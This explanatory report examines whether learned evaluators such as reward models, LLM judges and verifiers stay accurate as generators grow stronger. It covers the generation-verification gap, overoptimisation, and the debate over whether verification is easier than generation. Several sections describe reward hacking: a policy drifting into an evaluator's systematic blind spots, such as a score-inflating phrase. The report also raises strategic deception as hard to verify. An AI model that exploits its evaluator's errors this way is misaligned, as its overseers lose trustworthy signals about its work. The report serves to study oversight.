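# Whether learned evaluators can keep pace with the systems they evaluate

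## What does it mean for a learned evaluator to keep pace?

A learned evaluator is a machine-learning model that scores or accepts the outputs of another model, the generator. Developers of large language models use learned evaluators to pick the best of several candidate answers, to filter the text on which a later model will train, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and shifts towards those that score highly. People sometimes do this grading, but a long training run can need more scores than they have time to give. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that human preferences are also expensive, noisy and hard to observe. Researchers disagree about whether a learned evaluator can stay accurate as the generator gets stronger and searches harder for outputs that score well.

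### A model that writes and a model that grades

Cobbe and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built an early and simple version of the arrangement. They trained a language model, the generator, on a set of word problems just long enough for it to pick up the basic skills. They then had it write 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled every solution right or wrong, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. Given a new problem, the generator writes 100 solutions and the system returns the one the verifier ranks highest. With enough training problems, this beat a model that wrote only one answer.

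The labels in that experiment depended only on the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning counted as correct if it reached the right number. Mathematical proofs have no final number to compare. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes and checks proofs. Its developers trained a language-model verifier to find faults in proofs and used it to improve the proof writer. They then alternated between improving the verifier and using it to improve the writer again. Repeatedly updating an evaluator on the outputs of the generator it is training is called co-training.

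Learned evaluators come in three main kinds. A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a number. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one, so that it learns to score that one higher. A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade, and it typically returns a verdict or a mark on a short scale. A trained verifier learns from examples of good and bad work, as in the word-problem experiment. These kinds overlap. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) put prompted judges and trained verifiers under one heading, separate from checkers that are ordinary programs, such as a script that compares an answer with a key or runs code against tests.

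An evaluator can err by passing a bad output or scoring it highly (a false acceptance), or by turning down a good one (a false rejection). Gupta and Joshi define the false positive rate as the probability that the evaluator rewards an output, given that the output is bad, and the false negative rate as the probability that it rejects an output, given that the output is good. The error-detection rate, which many papers call the true negative rate, is the share of bad outputs that the evaluator rejects, or one minus the false positive rate. No single one of these rates is enough, because an evaluator that rejects everything detects every error but is useless, since it also rejects every good output.

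All of these definitions presuppose some true quality that the evaluator is supposed to measure. An answer key supplies it for a word problem, but nothing does for an essay or a piece of advice, so experimenters have to choose a substitute. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, for instance, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They trained much smaller reward models, of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on its preferences. The large model is then the "gold" reward and the small ones are proxies for it, so experimenters can measure how far a proxy diverges from it.

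### What an evaluator adds

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, give a definition of how much an evaluator is worth to a generator. Write J(f) for the average true quality of the outputs of a generator f. Let an evaluator g score those outputs, and reweight them so that high-scoring outputs count for more. The generation-verification gap is the resulting gain in quality:

gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g's scores) − J(f)

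In their worked example, a babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, so the right answer is $10. The generator writes five solutions. Three reach $10, one gets $6 by treating 50 minutes as half an hour, and one gets $8 by making the same mistake and adding an invented $2 bonus. Average quality is therefore 60%. The evaluator passes two of the $10 solutions and the $8 one. It rejects the $6 solution and, wrongly, the third $10 one. Two of the three solutions that pass are right, or 66.7%, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points.

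This evaluator is poor. It accepted one of two wrong solutions and rejected one of three right ones. It still helps, because a filter raises the average whenever right solutions pass more often (here, two in three) than wrong ones (one in two). Song and colleagues state more generally that the gap is positive whenever the weights correlate positively with true quality on the generator's own outputs.

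The size of the gap also depends on the generator. If 99% of a generator's answers are already right, no evaluator can add more than one percentage point, and the remaining mistakes are probably subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the room left for improvement. In the babysitting example, the gain is 6.7 points out of a possible 40, so the relative gap is about 17%.

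*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses "generation-verification gap" for nearly the opposite quantity. There the gap is the share of problems on which at least one sampled answer is right, minus the share on which the evaluator selects a right one. A large gap in this sense means that the evaluator often fails to select a right answer when one is available. The babysitting example would have a gap of 33.3 points on this definition if the system chose at random among the solutions that passed. The rest of this report uses the term in Song and colleagues' sense.

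### Searching and training against a score

A filter only discards some of the generator's outputs. Best-of-n draws n outputs and keeps only the one the evaluator scores highest. Cobbe and colleagues' system used best-of-100. Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself, called the policy in that setting, by making high-scoring outputs more probable.

Both methods change the distribution of the generator's outputs, and the usual measure of that change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output the new policy produces, we divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one and take the logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms, and it is zero if nothing has changed. In the babysitting example, the filter leaves three of the five solutions, so the probability of each remaining solution rises from 1/5 to 1/3, and the divergence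 is the natural logarithm of 5/3, about 0.51. If a policy came to always give an answer it used to give once in a hundred tries, the divergence would be about 4.6.

During training, developers commonly subtract β times this divergence from the score to keep the policy near its starting point. Song and colleagues note that the ideal result of such training is to multiply each output's old probability by exp(score/β), then rescale. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is thus another way of reweighting, and a smaller β means more optimisation pressure. If the five solutions score 1 for a pass and 0 for a rejection, the share of right answers rises from 60% to 63.4% at β = 1 and to 66.6% at β = 0.2. It can't exceed 66.7% at any β, because the $8 solution has the same score as the two right ones.

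That is a mild outcome, since the pressure only stops helping. To study the effect of increasing pressure, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tracked the gold reward as a function of KL divergence under best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Overoptimisation is the regime in which the evaluator's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. A related term, reward hacking, refers to the generator earning a high score through the evaluator's mistakes instead of by doing the task.

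### Three senses of keeping pace

Someone who claims that evaluators are keeping pace with generators might mean accuracy on a fixed test set, which is what benchmarks report. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues (2025) define a reward model's accuracy as how often it ranks two outputs in the same order as the true reward, and observe that developers mostly measure it on existing datasets of ranked pairs.

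In training, though, the reward model scores only what the current policy writes. Razin and colleagues warn that the benchmark figure may be misleading if those outputs differ much from the ones in the benchmark. So the claim that an evaluator keeps pace might instead concern its accuracy on the current generator's ordinary outputs, and someone has to measure that accuracy again whenever the generator changes. Gupta and Joshi found that almost every error rate in the literature they surveyed came from a fixed set of outputs.

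Finally, the claim might concern accuracy on outputs selected because the evaluator itself scored them highly. Best-of-n returns these outputs and reinforcement learning reinforces them, so this accuracy determines what the user gets. A high benchmark score does not guarantee it. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a reward-model benchmark, also trained policies against some of the reward models it tested. In one group of eight reward models, benchmark accuracy ranged from 55.5% to 68.5%. The policy trained against the most accurate one scored 59.8 on other tests, while the policy trained against the least accurate scored 60.7.

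An evaluator can do well on ordinary outputs and still fail when its scores are used to select among them. Suppose that of every 1,000 solutions a generator writes, 600 are right, 399 are wrong in familiar ways, and one is wrong but contains an odd phrase that raises its score. The evaluator gives right solutions 0.9, familiar mistakes 0.2 and the odd solution 0.99, and it passes anything above 0.5. It makes no errors on a fixed test set collected before the odd solution appeared, and it is 99.9% accurate on the current generator's ordinary outputs. An auditor who graded 500 fresh outputs by hand would have a 61% chance of missing the problem. But if the system generates n solutions and picks the one with the highest score, it will pick an odd solution whenever the n solutions include one.

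| Solutions drawn (n) | Average score of the chosen solution | Chosen solutions that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 60% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 99% |
| 100 | 0.91 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 0.99 | under 1% |

The score rises with every row of the table. True quality rises at first, because the evaluator can distinguish right solutions from familiar mistakes, then collapses once the draw is large enough to include the oddity. Reinforcement learning leads to the same collapse without thousands of draws per question. By the formula above, 99.5% of the policy's solutions are right at β = 0.1, but only 7% are right at β = 0.01.

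The evaluator in this example had very high coverage, meaning the share of possible failures, or of reachable outputs, that it judges correctly. It failed because of the kind of mistake it made. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if it is equally likely to fall on any output of the same true quality, and systematic if it depends on some property of the output, such as its format or a keyword. A policy can exploit a systematic false acceptance if it can produce the triggering property often enough for training to reinforce it. Gupta and Joshi suspect that fixed-set audits understate how often policies produce outputs with such properties, though they add that nobody has yet measured this directly in reinforcement learning.

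### The dispute

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI when he wrote *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, argues there that people with AI assistance can keep supervising harder and harder tasks as long as evaluating work is easier than producing it, because this gives them an advantage over AI generators about as smart as they are. The same argument applies when the evaluator is itself a model. If two models are equally capable and evaluation is the easier job, the evaluator should stay ahead. Developers can also build each new evaluator from the latest model, so its ability need not fall behind.

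Leike allows that outputs designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones, and the opposing argument builds on this point. A generator selected for high scores needs to find only one kind of bad output that scores well, while the evaluator has to be right about every output the generator can reach. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, made this argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). When a helper model supplies the training signal for a main model, training partly rewards the main model for exploiting the helper. FAR.AI's researchers also suspect that worst-case performance will continue to lag behind average performance as models improve. If so, a more capable generator makes the problem worse, because it can reach more of the unusual outputs that the evaluator still misjudges. Wang and colleagues likewise expect a policy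 that has become more capable than its evaluator to move straight into the evaluator's blind spots.

A reader can accept that judging is easier than generating and still side with FAR.AI. Checking a proof may well take less skill than writing it, which would favour the evaluator on the generator's ordinary outputs. But this advantage may not extend to outputs that survive a hard search. That depends on whether added ability removes the evaluator's remaining mistakes faster than it helps the generator find them.

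## Why might judging be easier than producing?

Arguments that judging is easier than producing come from complexity theory, learning theory and ordinary experience. They don't depend on one another, and they cover different tasks. For example, the reason a factorisation is easy to check has little to do with the reason a reward model might need few examples.

### Solutions that are quick to check

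Multiplying 83 by 97 gives 8,051 and takes under a minute on paper. Someone given only 8,051 could find its factors by dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and so on, and would succeed at the twenty-third prime. The difference in work grows quickly with the size of the number. Two more digits mean about ten times as many possible divisors, but only a little more multiplication. If a number is the product of two 300-digit primes, a computer can check the factors in a fraction of a second, but no published method would find them on ordinary computers in a human lifetime.

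Roughly, NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve from scratch within such a limit. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the proposed solution and solve the problem itself. Most computer scientists believe that NP also contains problems outside P. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike cites this belief first among his reasons for thinking evaluation is easier than generation, and adds that, with known algorithms, checking is also easier than solving for proof search and many graph problems. But nobody has proved that P and NP differ, and even a proof would not show that factoring in particular is hard.

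The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) applies the idea more widely in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve because the solver has to try many candidates, but a checker only has to look at nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. Wei's other example, a website like Instagram, has no formal definition, but a team of engineers needs years to write the code, while checking that the site works is quick. Wei claims this asymmetry only for some tasks, and the Instagram example depends on what "works" means. A visitor can see within minutes whether photos load, but not whether the site leaks passwords.

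### Learning to score and learning to act

Anyone who checks a Sudoku already knows the rules, but a learned evaluator has to infer its rules from examples. We therefore also need to know how many examples learning to judge takes compared with learning to produce.

One argument is that the rule for scoring behaviour is often simpler than the behaviour that scores best. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) traces this argument to work by Ng and Russell in 2000. In a maze, the scoring rule only has to rank reaching the exit without going through a wall above everything else, while a policy has to specify which way to turn in every cell. If the learner has only a small set of simple rules to choose from, a few examples will eliminate the wrong ones, so the scoring rule should take less data to learn than the policy.

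However, developers usually build a reward model from the same network as the policy and change only the last layer. The learner then has as many candidate scoring rules as candidate policies, so the argument no longer holds. Nor can a reward model add information about what people prefer to the data it is trained on. Swamy and colleagues prove that training a reward model on people's preferences and then optimising a policy against it yields the same policy as training on the preferences directly, provided that every candidate reward function corresponds to one candidate policy and training finds the exact optimum.

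Yet in their experiments, training a reward model first helped. They trained models to summarise posts, using human choices between pairs of summaries. One policy learned directly from the pairs. For another, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same network. This second policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post and trained on the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. With GPT-4o as the judge, its win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher than the first policy's, and the advantage held as they varied the amount of preference data.

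Their explanation is that training favours simple functions even in a large network. The reward model therefore finds a simple scoring rule quickly, and the policy only has to search among behaviours that are best under some simple rule. To test this, they looked for tasks where scoring should be no simpler than writing. Two-word summaries leave almost nothing to plan, and the advantage of training against a reward model shrank to about one point. The advantage disappeared in another test, which scored each summary by how many of its words appeared, in order, in a reference summary. A reward model for that task has to memorise the references, and a policy that had memorised them could copy them out. GPT-4o supplied the preferences for the two-word task, but this doesn't seem to explain the smaller advantage, because training against a reward model still helped when GPT-4o labelled full-length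 summaries.

This is decent evidence that a reward model can be easier to learn than a policy, at least for summarising. It is also evidence that the advantage depends on the task. Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage to disappear with unlimited data, since enough examples would show the best behaviour in every situation.

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) gives a more precise version of the statistical argument, in which a verifier's error shrinks like 1/n with n training examples and an imitator's only like 1/√n. *Learn from What We HAVE* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to justify adding a verifier to a robot that opens doors. Two doors can look identical even when one needs a push and the other a pull, so a robot that imitates successful examples sees conflicting actions for the same view.

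In this setting, a language model may write up to H tokens (word fragments) on each problem. It gets no points until it reaches a correct solution, then one point for every token after that. A solution that arrives 200 tokens into a budget of 1,000 gets about 800 points. One training method has a model imitate n correct solutions from an expert, without using any scores. The other samples n solutions from the starting model, has an annotator score them, trains a verifier to predict the scores, and then trains a model to write solutions that the verifier scores highly.

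For any imitator, Setlur and colleagues prove that there is some expert and some reward for which it falls short of the expert by at least

σ × √(log|Π′| / n)

up to a constant. Here Π′ is a set of possible experts that n examples can't tell apart, and σ measures how much the expected reward varies with the expert's choices from one token to the next. When solutions to a problem vary a lot in length, σ can be as large as a fixed fraction of H. For the verifier, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its average error on the starting model's outputs is at most

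H × log(|R|/δ) / n

up to constants and logarithms of H, where R is the set of candidate reward functions. The policy trained against the verifier then falls short of the best allowed expert by at most a similar amount, divided by a constant c₀. With a hundred times as many examples, the verifier's bound is a hundred times smaller, and the imitator's is only ten times smaller.

Standard learning theory makes the two rates plausible. Suppose one candidate reward function is exactly right and the annotator makes no mistakes. A candidate that is wrong on 1% of outputs then has only a 0.004% chance of agreeing with all 1,000 scored examples, so the examples quickly rule out bad candidates. An imitator, by contrast, has to estimate how often the expert makes each choice, which is like estimating a coin's bias. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time takes on the order of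 10,000 tosses.

The rates depend on several assumptions. The true reward must be among the candidates. The starting model's solutions must vary widely in how many tokens they need, and at least a fixed share c₀ of them must beat the model's own average by a clear margin. The experts in the comparison must not differ too much from the starting model. The policy must also train against the least favourable verifier that still fits the data, which limits how much it can gain from one verifier's mistakes. The verifier's error is bounded only on average over the starting model's ordinary outputs, so the bound alone does not cover outputs selected by an intensive search.

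Setlur and colleagues also state that they do not assume verifying is easier to learn than generating. Their result compares training on scores with training on demonstrations. Scores show which differences between solutions matter, while a learner trained on demonstrations has to copy all of them. That is a good reason to train on scores, but it would be a mistake to cite the theorem as proof that judging is inherently easier. Li and colleagues come close to making this mistake when they compare the verifier's prediction error with the imitator's loss of reward, which is a different quantity. They also show that any verifier right more than half the time improves selection. If the generator and the verifier are each right 90% of the time, drawing one extra action cuts failures from 10% to 3%. That calculation assumes the verifier is equally likely to err on every action, so it leaves out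 the systematic errors that a policy can exploit.

### Judging in everyday life

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike relies mostly on practical examples to argue that judging is easier than producing. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in. Shoppers can compare two smartphones without being able to build either. Employers spend far less time assessing an employee's work than the employee spends doing it, and Leike argues that promotions and firings would be close to random if these assessments were uninformative.

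Leike's most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four three-hour reviews take 12 hours in total. Separate committees nevertheless agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, and on accepting papers rated highly enough for a talk or spotlight 94% of the time. The 77% is less impressive given that two committees each accepting a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that reviewers are right, since they can share a taste for the same superficial features. Leike claims only that reviewers can judge whether a paper belongs at NeurIPS, and leaves open whether such papers advance knowledge.

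He also gives exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is yours, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognising that some scrambled data is an encrypted dog. Nutritional supplements are another exception, because testing one takes laboratory equipment that buyers don't have, and the market is full of products that lack their advertised benefits.

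John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubts that everyday examples are a fair sample. In the discussion under his post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he suggests that people tend to outsource and sell the things that buyers can check. Sport seems to be a clear case, since few people would watch a game they couldn't follow. If he is right, these examples overstate how often judging is easier than producing, and they are weak evidence about work that nobody has yet managed to delegate.

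### Programs that halt

Wentworth's post replies to the argument from complexity theory. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the argument shows at most that checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check. Wentworth considers this a much less impressive claim. The argument doesn't show how many of the tasks we care about belong to that class.

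He then gives a task where judging is harder than producing. Writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running, is trivial because a single instruction to print "hello" will do, but deciding whether an arbitrary program halts is impossible. If someone had a checker that took any program and any input and always gave the right verdict, "halts" or "runs forever", we could write a program D that takes another program as input, uses the checker to find out what that program would do when run on its own text, and does the opposite. When D is run on its own text, it loops forever if the verdict is "halts" and stops if the verdict is "runs forever". Either way the checker is wrong about D, so no such checker can exist.

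The newsletter Computer Things explains Rice's theorem, which generalises the halting result: no algorithm can decide, for every program, any non-trivial property of what programs do. This rules out a perfect bug finder, but a bug finder could still work for a restricted class of programs.

Factoring gives a similar reversal. A generator can produce a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes, but recognising such a number apparently requires factoring it. The difficulty arises because the generator can start from the answer and show only the product. If it were given the product and had to find the primes, a judge could check its answer by multiplying them. Several people in the discussion objected to Wentworth's example on these grounds. In the usual argument, "generate" means solving a problem that someone else has set, whereas Wentworth's generator may choose any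 program.

They also pointed out that an evaluator only has to judge the program it is given, and a program with no loops obviously halts. Wentworth replies that an evaluator has to work on whatever it receives, which becomes hard when something is searching for inputs it gets wrong. He allows that this adversary may be implicit. A policy in training fits that description, since it moves towards whatever its evaluator scores highly, without any intention to deceive.

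### Sending back what cannot be checked

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied to Wentworth in the comments that an evaluator can reject work that is too hard to judge and ask for something easier to check. His example was a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments, but anyone can make a twelve-inch pile, so the person who asked can request a taller one. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts and gets one that halts only if it finds a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic can tell the programmer to try again.

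An evaluator of this kind can answer "not clear enough to pass" as well as "pass" or "fail". In the halting case, it could accept only programs in which every loop has a fixed maximum number of repetitions. It would then never pass a program that runs forever, but it would also turn away good programs. One program starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. It has stopped for every starting number anyone has tried, but nobody has proved that it always will, so a cautious evaluator would not pass it.

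The loss can extend to whole tasks, because a checker that never passes a bad program must refuse every solution to some tasks that have solutions. Suppose all the programs a cautious checker accepts are listed in order, and each takes a number and always returns a number. One task is to take a number k, run the kth listed program on k, and add one to the result. A program for this task always halts, but no program on the list performs it, because the kth program's answer on k is one less than the task requires.

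When an evaluator rejects good outputs, the generator can usually make up for it by producing more. Leike made this point in a 2022 online discussion about having AI systems do alignment research (research on making AI do what people intend). He wrote that avoiding bad proposals matters much more than catching every good one, since more computation can make up for the good ones missed. Suppose an evaluator passes 5% of good outputs and 0.1% of bad ones. The number of attempts needed, and the share of accepted outputs that are bad, both depend on how often the generator produces good work.

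| Good outputs among those drawn | Draws per output passed | Bad outputs among those passed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33 | 1% |
| 10% | 169 | 15% |
| 1% | 671 | 66% |

An evaluator that refuses nearly everything works well on an easy task. On a task where only one output in a hundred is good, the same evaluator passes two bad outputs for every good one, because it judges 99 bad outputs for every good one and occasionally accepts a bad one by mistake. Extra computation doesn't help with that. Christiano's answer therefore holds fully for the loop checker, which never accepts a bad output, and less well for a learned evaluator, which occasionally does.

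An evaluator can ask for another output when it has low confidence in the first, but this doesn't help when it confidently accepts a wrong one. Wentworth objected that asking again is unpromising against an adversary, who would look for cases that fool both the evaluator and the person using it.

### A refrigerator and a contractor's code

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth describes looking around his house at things he has bought, such as a refrigerator. He expects close study of almost any of them to reveal a flaw that makes his life worse and would have been worth paying to remove. Manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws because buyers don't notice them. In the comments, he gives the example of a sore neck. People adjust to a badly placed screen without thinking, feel the pain hours later, and don't easily trace it to the desk.

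Asked whether he still believed that P and NP differ, Wentworth said he probably did, but that most real problems lie outside NP. He said, for example, that he could not write a test that a refrigerator passes only if it is the best one for him by his own long-term values. Even a purported proof would not help, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to check its assumptions. Another commenter replied that this has nothing to do with complexity classes, since counting all the solutions to a logical formula is probably outside NP too, yet anyone can describe a slow program that does it, while nobody can describe a program that tests whether a refrigerator is the best one for him.

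That seems right, and it limits what complexity theory can tell us about learned evaluators. The refrigerator is hard to judge because there is no standard to judge it against, not because computing time is short. A reward model learns from people's choices. If buyers overlook a flaw, their choices don't reflect it, and the model could reproduce those choices perfectly and still miss the flaw.

Code from a contractor is a harder test of whether judging is easier than producing, because the standard is clearer. The buyer wants the code to do its job and have no security holes. Wentworth notes that software can formally prove such properties, but that stating exactly what you want in a formal language can take as much work as writing the code. Leike worries that if an AI system's code might be malicious, nobody can safely run it before reviewing it, and rewriting the program from scratch could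 then be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

Christiano responds by applying the asymmetry a second time. It is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security hole, but usually easy to confirm a correct report of one, since the report can include an input that triggers it. An evaluator with an AI assistant that searches for holes would only need to check the assistant's reports. Schemes in which models criticise or debate each other build on this idea. *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, offers related support from the theory of programs. It compares finding true statements about a program with checking statements supplied by someone else, and concludes that finding them is harder.

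Someone in the discussion pointed out that this leaves a problem unsolved, because a confirmed report establishes that a hole exists, but the buyer wants to know that none exists. That is a claim about every possible input, which fixing reported holes one at a time never fully establishes. If the assistant reports no holes, how much that should reassure the buyer depends on how good the assistant is at finding them.

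Christiano then asked for a real counterexample, in which a software vulnerability is hard to confirm even after someone points it out. Wentworth answered that we would mostly fail to notice such cases even if they were common, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence. He suggested looking at contests for deliberately obscure code, and at juries, which often seem to go wrong even after lawyers point out the flaws in each other's arguments. Another participant replied that juries might be unreliable for other reasons. Wentworth is right that unnoticed failures leave little evidence, but he could use the same reasoning to dismiss almost any run of successes. It would be more informative to plant known flaws, report them, and count how often evaluators accept the reports.

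### Easier than producing, or easy enough

Much of this disagreement comes from treating two claims as one. The first is that judging takes less effort than producing. The second is that judging is easy enough, meaning that the evaluator's errors stay within what its user can tolerate. If a program takes 1,000 hours to write and 100 to check properly, checking is ten times easier, but someone with only ten hours still can't check it properly.

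*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* describes Christiano as finding it generally easy to verify solutions, and so believing that delegating work is viable in some deep sense. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replies in the comments that the claim was only ever that verification is easier than generation. He argues that a refrigerator with hidden flaws counts against this claim only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing the flaws. Mark Xu, who worked with Christiano at the Alignment Research Center, also rejects the summary, saying that Christiano thinks it is hard to judge whether someone is good at their job.

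Christiano's own comments are more qualified than the summary. Under Wentworth's earlier post, he wrote that in plenty of cases verification is not easier than generation, and that he was unsure how much those cases mattered. In the 2022 discussion of alignment research, Wentworth argued that only a small fraction of the proposals that look good to a reviewer are good, so a system that searches for approval will mostly find bad ones. Christiano replied that the argument would apply equally to human authors and ignores how capable the reviewer is. He agreed that in short evaluations, fooling the reviewer is obviously easier than doing good work. In long ones, with equally well-informed critics pointing out holes, he thought that doing good work quickly becomes easier than fooling the reviewer, depending on the kind of work.

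He also had no doubt that recognising a good cryptographic system is easier than inventing one, even though experts often make mistakes. Another participant asked how the two compare in effort once we include learning to judge. Cryptographers spent decades discovering the attacks that a cipher has to withstand. With that knowledge, designing AES, the standard cipher, may have taken a tenth as much effort, and nobody has proved even AES secure. By this reasoning, a quick judgment can depend on a great deal of earlier learning, which a learned evaluator also has to acquire somehow.

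Xu also objects that *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* blurs the claim that some properties are hard to verify with the much stronger claim that all or most of the important ones are. Wentworth replies that he doesn't need the stronger claim. If a system needs some property to be safe, and nobody can verify that property, then nobody can delegate the work of making the system safe, however easy the other properties are to check. His candidates include whether the system is strategically deceptive and whether its concept of a human extends to new situations as ours does. Xu answers that deception takes many forms, and developers can check for some of them. They can also gather evidence about whether their training method tends to produce deceptive systems, and change the method or stop using it if it does.

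Xu's point is a good reason to keep checking what can be checked. But the unchecked properties matter more as optimisation continues, because a generator trained on the checkable ones will soon satisfy nearly all of them. The remaining differences between its good and bad outputs will then lie mostly in properties its evaluator does not measure. Christiano expects honest work to become the easier option when evaluation is long and has help from capable critics, but a reward model in a training run typically processes each output once and returns a number.

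## Are language models better at judging than at producing?

One way to test this is to have a model grade its own answers and see whether the ones it prefers are better. The judge and the generator are then equally capable, because they are the same model. Most such experiments use the grades only to filter or choose among the answers, not to train the model.

### Early verifiers and critics

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* gave early evidence that a verifier can substantially improve the accuracy of a generator of the same size. It used GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school maths problems that each take two to eight steps of arithmetic. Using a verifier to choose among 100 solutions raised accuracy by about as much as making the model 30 times larger. The verifier didn't help when there were few training problems, probably because it memorised right answers before it learned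 to recognise sound reasoning. A verifier much smaller than its generator still helped, and Cobbe and colleagues suspected that it relied on coarse cues instead of checking the work thoroughly.

However, the generator learned from one written solution to each of 7,500 training problems, while the verifier learned from 100 attempts at each problem, each labelled right or wrong. Some of the gain may come from those labels.

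Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, came closer to a fair comparison by training the same model for both jobs. At each of five scales, a model learned to answer questions, judge whether an answer contained a flaw, and write a critique pointing out the flaw. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage. To measure how well a model could discriminate, they sampled two answers and kept the one the model considered less likely to be flawed. To measure how well it could critique, they had the model criticise both answers, asked a person how serious each criticism was, and kept the answer with the less serious criticism.

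Both methods improved on a single random answer, except on tasks the model couldn't do at all. The model's yes-or-no verdicts picked better answers than its critiques did for summaries and logic puzzles, but the critiques did better for addition and reading comprehension. On summaries the difference did not shrink as models grew, so even the larger models seemed to detect flaws that they could not put into words. Another explanation from Saunders and colleagues is that a model might guess from the writing style which worker's answers a summary resembles, and predict flaws because that worker tends to make mistakes.

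The summary results also depend on human ratings, and people missed many flaws. They found flaws in 54% of the model's summaries without help, and in 78% when they could see the model's critiques. In summaries that someone had deliberately made misleading, the critiques raised the share of planted flaws people found from 27% to 45%. This is good evidence that critiques help people, but it makes the human ratings an uncertain measure of how well the models judged.

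### Grading answers to mathematics problems

In arithmetic, an answer key removes that uncertainty. Song and colleagues, whose definition of the generation-verification gap we are using, ran the broadest study of self-judging. They had each model write 128 answers to each question and then grade each answer once. They tested seven model families (three generations of Qwen, three of Llama, and Yi-1.5), using versions that had not been further trained to follow instructions because that training could confound the comparison.

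The researchers tried several ways of asking a model to grade answers. In the multiple-choice method, the model labels an answer correct or incorrect, and the answer's score is the probability the model gives to "correct". In two other methods, the model first explains its reasoning and then gives either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 1 to 10. The researchers also ran knockout tournaments, in which the model compares answers in pairs.

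The table gives the gain in accuracy on GSM8K, in percentage points, when Qwen-1.5 models filtered their own answers. Song and colleagues label these figures as relative gaps, but they match the absolute gaps given elsewhere in the paper.

| Model size (parameters) | Multiple choice | Reasoned verdict | Reasoned mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −1.62 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| 1.8 billion | 2.36 | 1.04 | 0.95 |
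| 4 billion | 4.55 | 2.26 | 2.14 |
| 7 billion | 7.46 | 3.98 | 1.84 |
| 14 billion | −6.09 | 1.79 | 1.69 |
| 32 billion | −2.30 | 3.07 | 1.84 |
| 72 billion | 4.61 | 3.43 | 2.47 |

The smallest model gained nothing from judging its own answers, although it solved some of the problems. Song and colleagues report the same for Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B under nearly all methods, and infer that a model needs some minimum ability to reason and follow instructions before it can judge itself. But their figures also show gains under multiple choice, of 3.4 points for Qwen-2 0.5B and 2.2 for Llama-2 7B.

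For larger models, the gains were mostly real but modest, and they depended on how the question was asked. Multiple choice produced the largest gain in the table, at 7 billion parameters, and also the largest loss, at 14 billion, where the negative gap means that the model preferred its own wrong answers. For the 7-billion model, scores from the three methods were only weakly correlated (0.18 to 0.39), so a single method is a poor measure of how well a model can judge.

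The absolute gain doesn't rise steadily with model size, partly because better models leave less to correct. The relative gap adjusts for this. Under some methods, including the reasoned mark, it rose steadily with the computation used in pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of text). Song and colleagues conjecture that the relative gap is linear in the logarithm of that computation, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. The trend is plausible but not well established, because the slope differs between model families and some families have very few data points (Llama-2 has three sizes).

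Pre-training improves a model at many things at once, but training it only to produce better answers may not make it a better judge. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained to generate answers did not become correspondingly better at checking their own, even on the same task. Models trained only to check their own answers solved problems about as accurately as those trained to solve them, and sometimes more accurately, with much shorter reasoning. These results suggest that a developer who trains a generator hard on some task can't assume a judge built from it has improved as much.

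### Sudoku and trivia

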